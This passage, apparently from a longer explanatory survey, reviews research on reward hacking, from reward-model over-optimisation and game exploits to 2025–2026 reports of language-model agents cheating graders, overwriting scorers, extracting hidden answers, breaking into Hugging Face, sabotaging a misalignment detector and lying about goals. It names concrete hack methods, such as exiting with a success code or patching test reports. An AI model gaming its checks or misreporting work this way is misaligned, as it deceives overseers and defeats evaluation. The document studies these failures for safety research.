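A reward model can also fail when its human judges are right, because it is trained on only a limited number of their judgements. To measure this, researchers would need human ratings at many stages of training, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

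They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured the distance from the starting policy as

d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence that developers commonly use to keep a policy close to its starting point. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score started at 0 and followed these curves:

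- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
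| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, but the gold score peaks at about 150 answers, and choosing from 60,000 gives a lower gold score than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

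Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5, and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

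A larger language model did not over-optimise more. The model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This differs from the traffic task, where only larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

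### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, so an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is expected to score 1 point above average on the gold score. Such noise reduces the benefit of optimisation, but the gold score still rises with the proxy.

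Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold model was also imperfect, since it rated the pothole answer slightly above "A sponge".

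Dharna and colleagues retell a more extreme case from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally over-optimised a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Given any story to continue, the model steered it towards a wedding party. Once, it ended the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. This was a reward hack, because the model was maximising its reward. Christiano suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment would be more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

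### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. They also calculated that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model k times would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. With β at 0.5 and d at 2.7, splitting training into two rounds would add about 0.94. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in each round, which they did not test.

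Their experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

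The 2025 proof that, for some methods, the true reward changes direction at most once fits the general shape of these curves. But the other results from 2025 and 2026 described in the section on theory complicate the advice to use a more accurate reward model, because accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective for training.

The gold curves also do not measure mistakes like the one with the claw. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and its judge, but people's answers may also differ from what they want. A larger reward model trained on those answers would not close this second gap.

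### A hallucinated oracle

The judgements can come from a language model instead of people. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 pairs of short messages from NetHack, such as "The door opens", and asked which was the better sign for a player. They trained a reward model on its answers and used the model's output as a bonus for an agent learning to play. The agent gained less from repeating itself because the bonus for a message shrank each time it reappeared in the same game.

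The bonus greatly improved exploration. An agent trained on the bonus alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score. The agent trained on the score must have been stuck, because policies with a higher score existed.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a task in which the agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With the bonus added to the task reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games by their account, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues, but it almost never left the first level.

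Instead, it waited there, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, which it killed and ate. Eating the mould causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then had to survive near a monster, without attacking it, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check used only what appeared on the screen, so it marked the task as complete.

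This is reward hacking, caused by a flaw in the check. An agent trained only on the task reward never found the exploit because it played too poorly to test the check, so its failure could have been mistaken for evidence that the check was sound.

However, better exploration did not always lead to the exploit. Llama 2's knowledge had also made the intended solution reachable. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. It still did well when they counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, though it succeeded less often.

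### Items that were never crafted

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), researchers at OpenAI gave an agent prior knowledge by training it to imitate people playing Minecraft in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play. The agent received a reward for each item in the long sequence this requires, starting with logs, planks and a crafting table. A network that started from random weights received almost no reward.

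Dharna and colleagues describe a flaw in this reward. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use this phantom item, but the reward program counted it, so the agent learned to collect rewards this way. A phantom crafting table can't be used to make a pickaxe, so the exploit cut the agent off from later rewards.

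The researchers also trained a second agent that had extra practice at imitating the first few minutes of play, and it avoided this problem. It earned a reward of about 25, compared with 13 for the first agent, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games.

The phantom items were therefore a hack of one part of the reward but a poor strategy for the reward as a whole, much like flipping the brick. Whether a phantom item is the better choice depends on the player's skill. In an invented example, a phantom table earns a reward of 1 for certain, while an attempt to craft a real one succeeds 40% of the time. A beginner who can't do anything with a table averages only 0.4 from trying to craft it, so the phantom is better. If a player can use the real table to earn another 5 from later items, trying to craft it averages 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which is more than the phantom earns.

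It is less certain that the glitch held the first agent back. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers guessed it was the main reason the agent never learned even the steps needed for a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that this agent got as far as mining iron ore, which requires a working stone pickaxe. The paper suggests that the agent then got stuck because it was too unlikely to try smelting the ore. The glitch may have affected other runs, or slowed this one without stopping it.

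### When more skill leads to less hacking

In NetHack, a stronger explorer found an exploit that weaker agents had missed, while in Minecraft, an agent with better early skills avoided one. The exploits differed in whether they blocked later rewards. In NetHack, a hallucinated Oracle earned the full reward of 50, and no later reward depended on finding the real one. In Minecraft, a phantom crafting table earned its own reward but blocked all the rewards that required a working table.

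A more capable agent should therefore hack more when the exploit is the best policy under the written reward, and less when the exploit keeps it from earning more reward later. This suggests making later rewards depend on the agent having really completed the earlier steps, so that faking a step becomes less attractive as the agent improves. The last step still needs a reliable check because no later reward depends on it.

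The two cases are only weak evidence for this rule, because the agents differed in more than capability. The second Minecraft agent had also been trained to imitate people who crafted their tables properly, so it started with better habits. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised it for moving away from this starting policy. Without the penalty, its progress stalled after 100,000 games, probably because it forgot skills it had not yet had a chance to use. The penalty therefore had a benefit beyond that of stopping training early, because it preserved skills the agent needed later.

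### Puzzles with misleading labels

When one language model judges another's work, the text it reads can mislead it, as the camera misled the people watching the claw. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system Pourcel and colleagues built to generate varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote a puzzle and its solution to match a requested set of skills. A second read the code and labelled which skills from a list of ten the puzzle actually required. The system sorted the puzzles by these labels and aimed to have at least one for every combination of skills.

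In one test, the researchers started the collection with only three puzzles. The generator began to open its code with a comment listing skills the puzzle supposedly needed, such as tree traversal, even when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The labeller copied these skills into its labels instead of analysing the code. Most of the places in the collection filled up, so it looked varied when it wasn't.

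The generator had been asked for a puzzle that required particular skills, and may have just repeated the request in a comment. Dharna and colleagues say that it lied, which may attribute too much intent to it. Once the labeller accepted such comments, puzzles containing them could fill empty places in the collection. Whether or not the generator lied, the system was hacking its measure of variety, and a more thorough search would have filled the remaining places with more mislabelled puzzles.

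Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labeller only the solution's code, without the generator's comments. This removed the easiest way to mislead the labeller, though a generator could in principle still add unused code that looked like a tree traversal.

Rainbow Teaming, a related system, needed a different fix. It searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a classifier scored how unsafe each answer seemed. Some prompts were so strange that they also fooled the classifier into marking safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that did not work. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that a judge that compared answers with each other was harder to fool than one that scored them separately.

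## Language-model agents that cheat their graders, 2025 and 2026

A misleading comment can fool a language model that reads code, but it does not affect a test that runs the code. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained in November 2025 that developers have increasingly used automatic tests as the reward when they train language models to write software. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader checks each one, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Any attempt that passes the check therefore earns the reward, regardless of how it passes.

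Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. One solves it, one passes by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, and six fail. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common training method compares each attempt with this average. The real solution and the fake one both score 0.75 above it, so training strengthens them equally.

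Whether a model ends up mostly cheating or mostly solving problems honestly depends on how often it did each before training. In Shang and colleagues' simplified setting, the ratio between two answers with the same reward stays constant during training. If the model at first solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts and cheats successfully in 3%, training eliminates the failures and the model ends up cheating in 75% of attempts. If it solves an easy problem in 60% of attempts and cheats successfully in 3%, it ends up cheating in about 5%. This kind of training should therefore teach cheating mainly on tasks that the model can rarely do honestly.

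A cheat that earns full marks is reward hacking in the strict sense, because no honest solution can score higher.

### Special cases, altered scorers and stored answers

The simplest way to cheat a set of tests is to write a program that works only on those tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily do this or edit the test files. It compared three ways to detect cheating: extra tests that the agents had not seen, a language model as judge, and a check for edited files. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. A failed extra test is also ambiguous, because a program with an ordinary bug can fail it too.

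Agents also interfere with the scorer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes several cases involving OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its programs with one that always reported a perfect score. In another, METR asked it for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

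An agent can also copy an answer that it can access. NIST describes agents that were supposed to fix bugs in real software but searched the project's history for later versions of the code. Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models looking up benchmark answers on the web. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

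In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's independent investigation of August 2026 found that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, although Park and Shih (2026), in *Margin of Safety #63*, described the break-in as an attempt to extract the answers.

### How often models cheat

METR tested an early version of o3 on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, it found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that hacking may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different.

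METR began its count of cheating runs on RE-Bench with those whose scores were suspiciously high. HCAST caps every score at 1, so a high score there doesn't distinguish cheating from honest success, and METR instead had another language model flag suspicious runs. People then reviewed the flagged runs from both benchmarks.

METR also tried both methods on a single set of runs by an older model. Checking the high scores turned up three hacks, and the language model found four, including two of the same ones. If the methods miss hacks independently, the best estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five found. But both methods are likely to miss a subtle hack, so the true total could be higher. METR warned that its figures might be significant underestimates.

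*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids the detection problem by setting coding tasks that no model can pass honestly. In an invented example, the instructions ask for a function that adds two numbers, but one test requires 2 plus 2 to equal 5. Any pass therefore shows that the model cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, according to NIST, and *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheated more. This fits the pattern from NetHack, where a better player found an exploit that earned the full reward. But because honest attempts at these tasks always fail, the rates don't show how often the same models would cheat on tasks they could pass honestly.

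The widest comparison comes from Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of them for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
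| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gray Swan's announcement lists a slightly different set of top models, with rates from 0.7% to 9.5%, so it may be based on a different version of the results.

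Running each scenario once could only produce multiples of 4%, so these rates must combine several runs per scenario or use some kind of weighting. The press reports do not explain which, or how Gray Swan decided that a run was a hack. The overall rates also don't show how the cheating was distributed. A rate of 4.1% could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario and almost never in the others, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. METR's results for o3 show that the rate can vary enormously from task to task. A single scenario might account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the gap between 4% and 50%.

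Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells services to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* ("An army of 15,000 hackers from this AI startup tests Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini") lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its clients. The two worst models in the table come from these clients, so favouritism towards clients would not explain the ranking. But Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, but these cover other risks, and Nvidia's own models were among the worst for reward hacking.

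### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the treatment of cheating. A model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task length | Honest passes | Cheating passes | Failures | Success rate if cheats count as failures | If cheats count as successes | If cheats are left out |
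|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

If cheats count as failures, the success rate falls below 50% at a task length between 4 and 16 hours, or about 8 hours on a logarithmic scale. If they count as successes, the rate never drops to 50%, so the horizon is longer than any of the tasks. Leaving them out gives a horizon of 64 hours, but this depends on only two attempts at the longest task.

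METR had the same difficulty in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

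METR (2026) estimated the time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

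Each method has its own bias. Counting cheats as failures can underrate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting them as successes measures skill at cheating as well as at the task, and NIST points out that this penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions. Leaving them out removes mostly difficult tasks if the model cheats mostly on those.

METR therefore relied on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and on the general trend, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, supports this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR tested the model under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change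 its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, the low rates for OpenAI's models in December are not enough to show that the problem has gone away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

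### Do the models know?

METR points out that the agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was hacking its reward. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about what people want from software, and can often explain why cheating on a test is wrong.

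After o3 planned to copy the scorer's answer in the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user intended.

An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model recognised the problem while it was working, so METR also examined o3's chain of thought, the text it generates while reasoning before it acts. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about hacks, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring examples and ten random ones. The flagged examples contained explicit reasoning about hacks, which closely matched o3's visible output. This shows that o3 had planned the hacks, though not necessarily that it would have described them as wrong.

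METR added four instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. This suggests that it hadn't simply misunderstood the task. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that this scenario was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

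METR also paid people to do the same tasks, with more money for higher scores, but knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

Models may also treat a loophole as part of the challenge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, cites a study by Thaman in which models gave an explicit justification in 72% of hacking episodes. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. MIRI stresses that models reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat before ignoring it.

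Some cheating looks more habitual than calculated. In one METR task, agents often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. These attempts earned nothing, so they fail the first test for a hack. METR still counted them as reward hacking because training on other tasks may have taught the model to look for answers.

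The models receive no reward for their scores in METR's evaluations, so these cases are only indirect evidence about what the models learned in training. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a study that provides more direct evidence. Researchers further trained o3 on invented documents containing different claims about what graders reward, and found that o3 followed its grader more closely as its reinforcement learning progressed.

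### A hint with a price

A model can score on an impossible task only by cheating. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models an honest alternative and varied how many points they lost by using it. The models played against a strong program at chess and at tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, with four in a row to win. In tic-tac-toe, the model earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 point for a draw or defeat. It could ask for the best next move, but it lost a set number of points for each hint. It could also cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the board or by running the hint program directly to avoid the deduction.

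As the hint's point penalty rose, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all took the hint less often and cheated more. When the penalty was 11 points, winning with one hint scored −1, the same as losing, and these three models almost never took the hint. Three weaker models often did, which suggests that they were not weighing the points. In both games, GPT-5 cheated least and Gemini 3 Pro cheated most.

A player who cared only about points would cheat no matter how many points a hint deducted, because a stolen win earns the full 10. The models did not always cheat, so something must have counted against it. If that lowered the value of a stolen win by k points, a model should take one hint and win whenever the hint deducts fewer than k points. If k were always 5, the model would switch abruptly to cheating when the deduction reached 5. The models changed gradually instead, so k would have to vary between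 runs. Kroiz and colleagues did not establish what counted against cheating, but suggest a bias against it as one possibility.

Asking for a hint, the honest option, was also less useful than it seemed. The first player can always win this version of tic-tac-toe, and the opponent moved first and played perfectly, so even perfect hints could not have produced a win. Each run ended at the first hint, so no model found this out by trying. The results therefore show how models responded to what they were told about the hint, not to its real value. GPT-5 sometimes questioned in its reasoning whether a hint could help.

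When Kroiz and colleagues removed the hint, each model cheated either almost never or almost always. This result is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks without an honest alternative, because they can hide differences that appear when the model has a choice.

Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more in the official game after losing a practice game than after winning one. Just telling the models that they had lost had no significant effect on o3, and it increased GPT-5's cheating less than an actual loss did.

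To study whether GPT-5 recognised that it was cheating, the researchers restarted it 200 times from the point just after it had lost the practice game. It cheated in 43 of these runs. Summaries of its reasoning often included doubts, such as "It feels like cheating, even though the instructions don't directly forbid it". In other runs, GPT-5 suggested that the designers had deliberately made the game hackable.

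Among runs that considered an exploit, those that voiced ethical concerns were not significantly less likely to cheat. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the summaries may omit part of the reasoning. But a model can evidently describe an action as questionable and then do it, so such doubts in its reasoning don't guarantee honest behaviour.

### Loopholes in rules for people

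Laws and contracts, like graders, set measurable conditions but leave part of their purpose unwritten. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether reinforcement learning would find the gaps this leaves. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and 20 move the planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

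The language model in training reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes plans to earn a high score, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second language model works out what actions each plan involves, simulates the results and awards points. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system adds a rule against that loophole, and training continues.

One set of rules for airline tickets gives a point for every dollar the traveller saves and 50 points for arriving. Suppose a direct flight costs $400, and a ticket to a more distant city, with a stop where the traveller wants to go, costs $250. A traveller who gets off at the stop saves $150 and earns 150 points for the saving, though the airline's contract forbids getting off early. The trained model recommended doing this with only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final city. Its plan matched nine of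 the ten changes that had closed loopholes in the original rules.

Across the historical rules, the model's plans matched 61.25% of the real fixes, and 90.85% of the loopholes it found corresponded to a real fix. However, the same number of plans from the untrained model covered 53.75% of the fixes, so much of this ability came from what the model knew before training. Training directly on the fictional rules scored 52.1% on them, while sampling from the untrained model scored 60.6%. The best version trained only on the historical rules scored over 15 points higher on the fictional rules than direct training did. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a general skill of finding loopholes.

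A language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample pairs, but Liu and colleagues admit it can give broad plans too much credit. They present the simulations as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of real harm.

In runs extended to 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes as earlier ones were closed, often by adapting the same trick to the wording of the latest rule, though scores levelled off early. In a simulation of US drug-patent law, the system's first new rule resembled a 2003 reform that stopped drug companies from repeatedly obtaining 30-month delays against the same competitor. Later rules resembled a 2013 court decision, and then proposals that Congress had not passed as of 2026. The researchers suggest that lawmakers could use such runs to test a rule before it takes effect, with experts checking the results.

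As in the insulin task, whether the airline plan is reward hacking depends on whose goal counts. The reward was the traveller's score, and many travellers would be pleased with the cheaper ticket. But the plan defeated the airline's purpose, which the reward represented only through penalties for breaking the contract. When penalties in the historical rules were made 20 times as large, the model took longer to find the first loophole but still found most of them.

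The model often refused when the researchers asked it directly for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score. When they later asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37% as exploitative. It usually flagged those with obvious legal or ethical problems, but missed many that relied on ambiguous procedures or on interactions between several institutions' rules.

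## Whether learned cheating spreads, and what training can do, 2025 and 2026

A language model that earns reward by skipping the tests in one programming task may learn only that trick, or it may learn to look for weaknesses in other graded tasks. The SocioHack model did the latter when training on real rules improved its score on fictional ones. The model's behaviour may also get worse more generally, even in conversations that nobody grades. Researchers have to test the model on tasks unlike the ones it trained on, including some without a grader, to tell these outcomes apart.

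An earlier experiment gave them reason to expect the broadest change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on fixed examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. But the models learned to write insecure code from examples, not by searching for reward.

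### Hacks in Anthropic's own training tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking has the same effect, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used programming tasks from the company's real training runs. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, explain that the model learned about possible hacks in one of two ways. Either the prompt described them, or the researchers first trained the model on invented articles and blog posts that did. There were three hacks:

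- ending the program with a success code before any test had run
- returning an object that counts as equal to everything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds
- adding a file that changes the test report to "passed"

After the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also changed in other situations. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025), it reasoned in one test that it should hide its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers, and it made up a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people, though nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in programming tasks.

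The experiment shows what can happen once a model hacks, but gives less evidence about how often a model would start. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without the prompts or documents. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because the model and its training tasks were private.

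### Mixed results with open models

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models and the same three hacks. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a legal violation by a human colleague to gain more influence. In another, it can use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it.

The models learned to hack in most runs, but the wider effects varied by test and by random seed. One of the worst-affected models framed its colleague in 65% of trials, but its rate was 5.5% or lower on each of the other three tests reported. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, the model framed the colleague in 39% of trials. Two OpenAI models never learned to hack from the documents alone. Golechha and colleagues had to correct Anthropic's automatic judges, which sometimes classed garbled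 text from small models as scheming.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described the available hacks in the prompt. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time. Their misalignment scores rose as they learned, but models that never learned to hack showed no such increase.

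Yudelson and Ivanov gave their two models no information about hacks and let them find some by trial and error. Both learned to cheat frequently, and one often wrote "let's cheat" before it started. They also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong program. But training produced essentially no change on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour.

Even the cheating spread less than Yudelson and Ivanov expected. On new tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a collection of useful tricks instead of a general drive to get reward. A reader replied that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had also failed. If so, it happens less reliably than the published studies suggest. The catalogues of hacks have a similar bias, because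 they leave out the projects where nothing went wrong.

### Eighty flawed environments

Anthropic studied the question again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of Anthropic's environments that they knew were hackable. They think the resulting model is plausibly what Anthropic's normal training would produce without its efforts to prevent hacking.

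They tested the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulations of recent security incidents. In one based on the Hugging Face break-in, it stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key and attempted to take over the grader. In another, the instructions prohibited attacks on any target outside the test, but the model attacked other companies' systems even after describing them as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

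Hacker-Opus appeared normal when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

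OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour reward-seeking, which it defines as a model acting on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. It found that, at some points in their training, several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training plausibly contributed to the recent security incidents. The comparison with the earlier version of the model supports this. But they deliberately chose flawed environments, so the experiment can't show whether the OpenAI agents learned their behaviour the same way.

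### Why the studies may disagree

Researchers may disagree partly because they tested models in different settings. After its chat training, Anthropic's 2025 model also behaved well in conversation and badly in programming. Dubiński and colleagues show that ordinary tests can easily miss such a problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code.

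This doesn't explain everything, since the 2025 model sabotaged safety research and Hacker-Opus apparently did not. The variety of hacks may matter. A model that repeats three tricks may come to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs different tricks for different tasks may just learn the tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this as one explanation for their result, but admit that it is hard to distinguish from too little training.

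They also suggest that descriptions of hacks before training may matter, because documents about reward hacking could teach a model to treat it as a single trait that people associate with bad intentions. But the 2025 study found emergent misalignment even when only the prompt mentioned the hacks, so the documents aren't necessary. The choice of model is probably not the main reason either, because both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code.

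Astral Codex Ten proposes that a model may cheat without becoming generally malicious if it has an innocent explanation for cheating, such as passing its training. In Betley's original experiments, models trained to write insecure code for a security class seemed to stay normal. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled its training prompts.

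The writer Nostalgebraist, whose essay the same blog summarises, distinguishes reflexes from plans. In this theory, a model may use a clickbait style everywhere by reflex, but it will break into a website only when that helps it reach a goal. The theory comes from everyday use of the models, not an experiment, though it fits Hacker-Opus well. OpenAI also found no sign of a villainous persona in a model that took misaligned actions, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

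The studies differ in their models, tasks, hints and tests all at once, so comparing them can't settle which difference matters most.

### Permission to cheat

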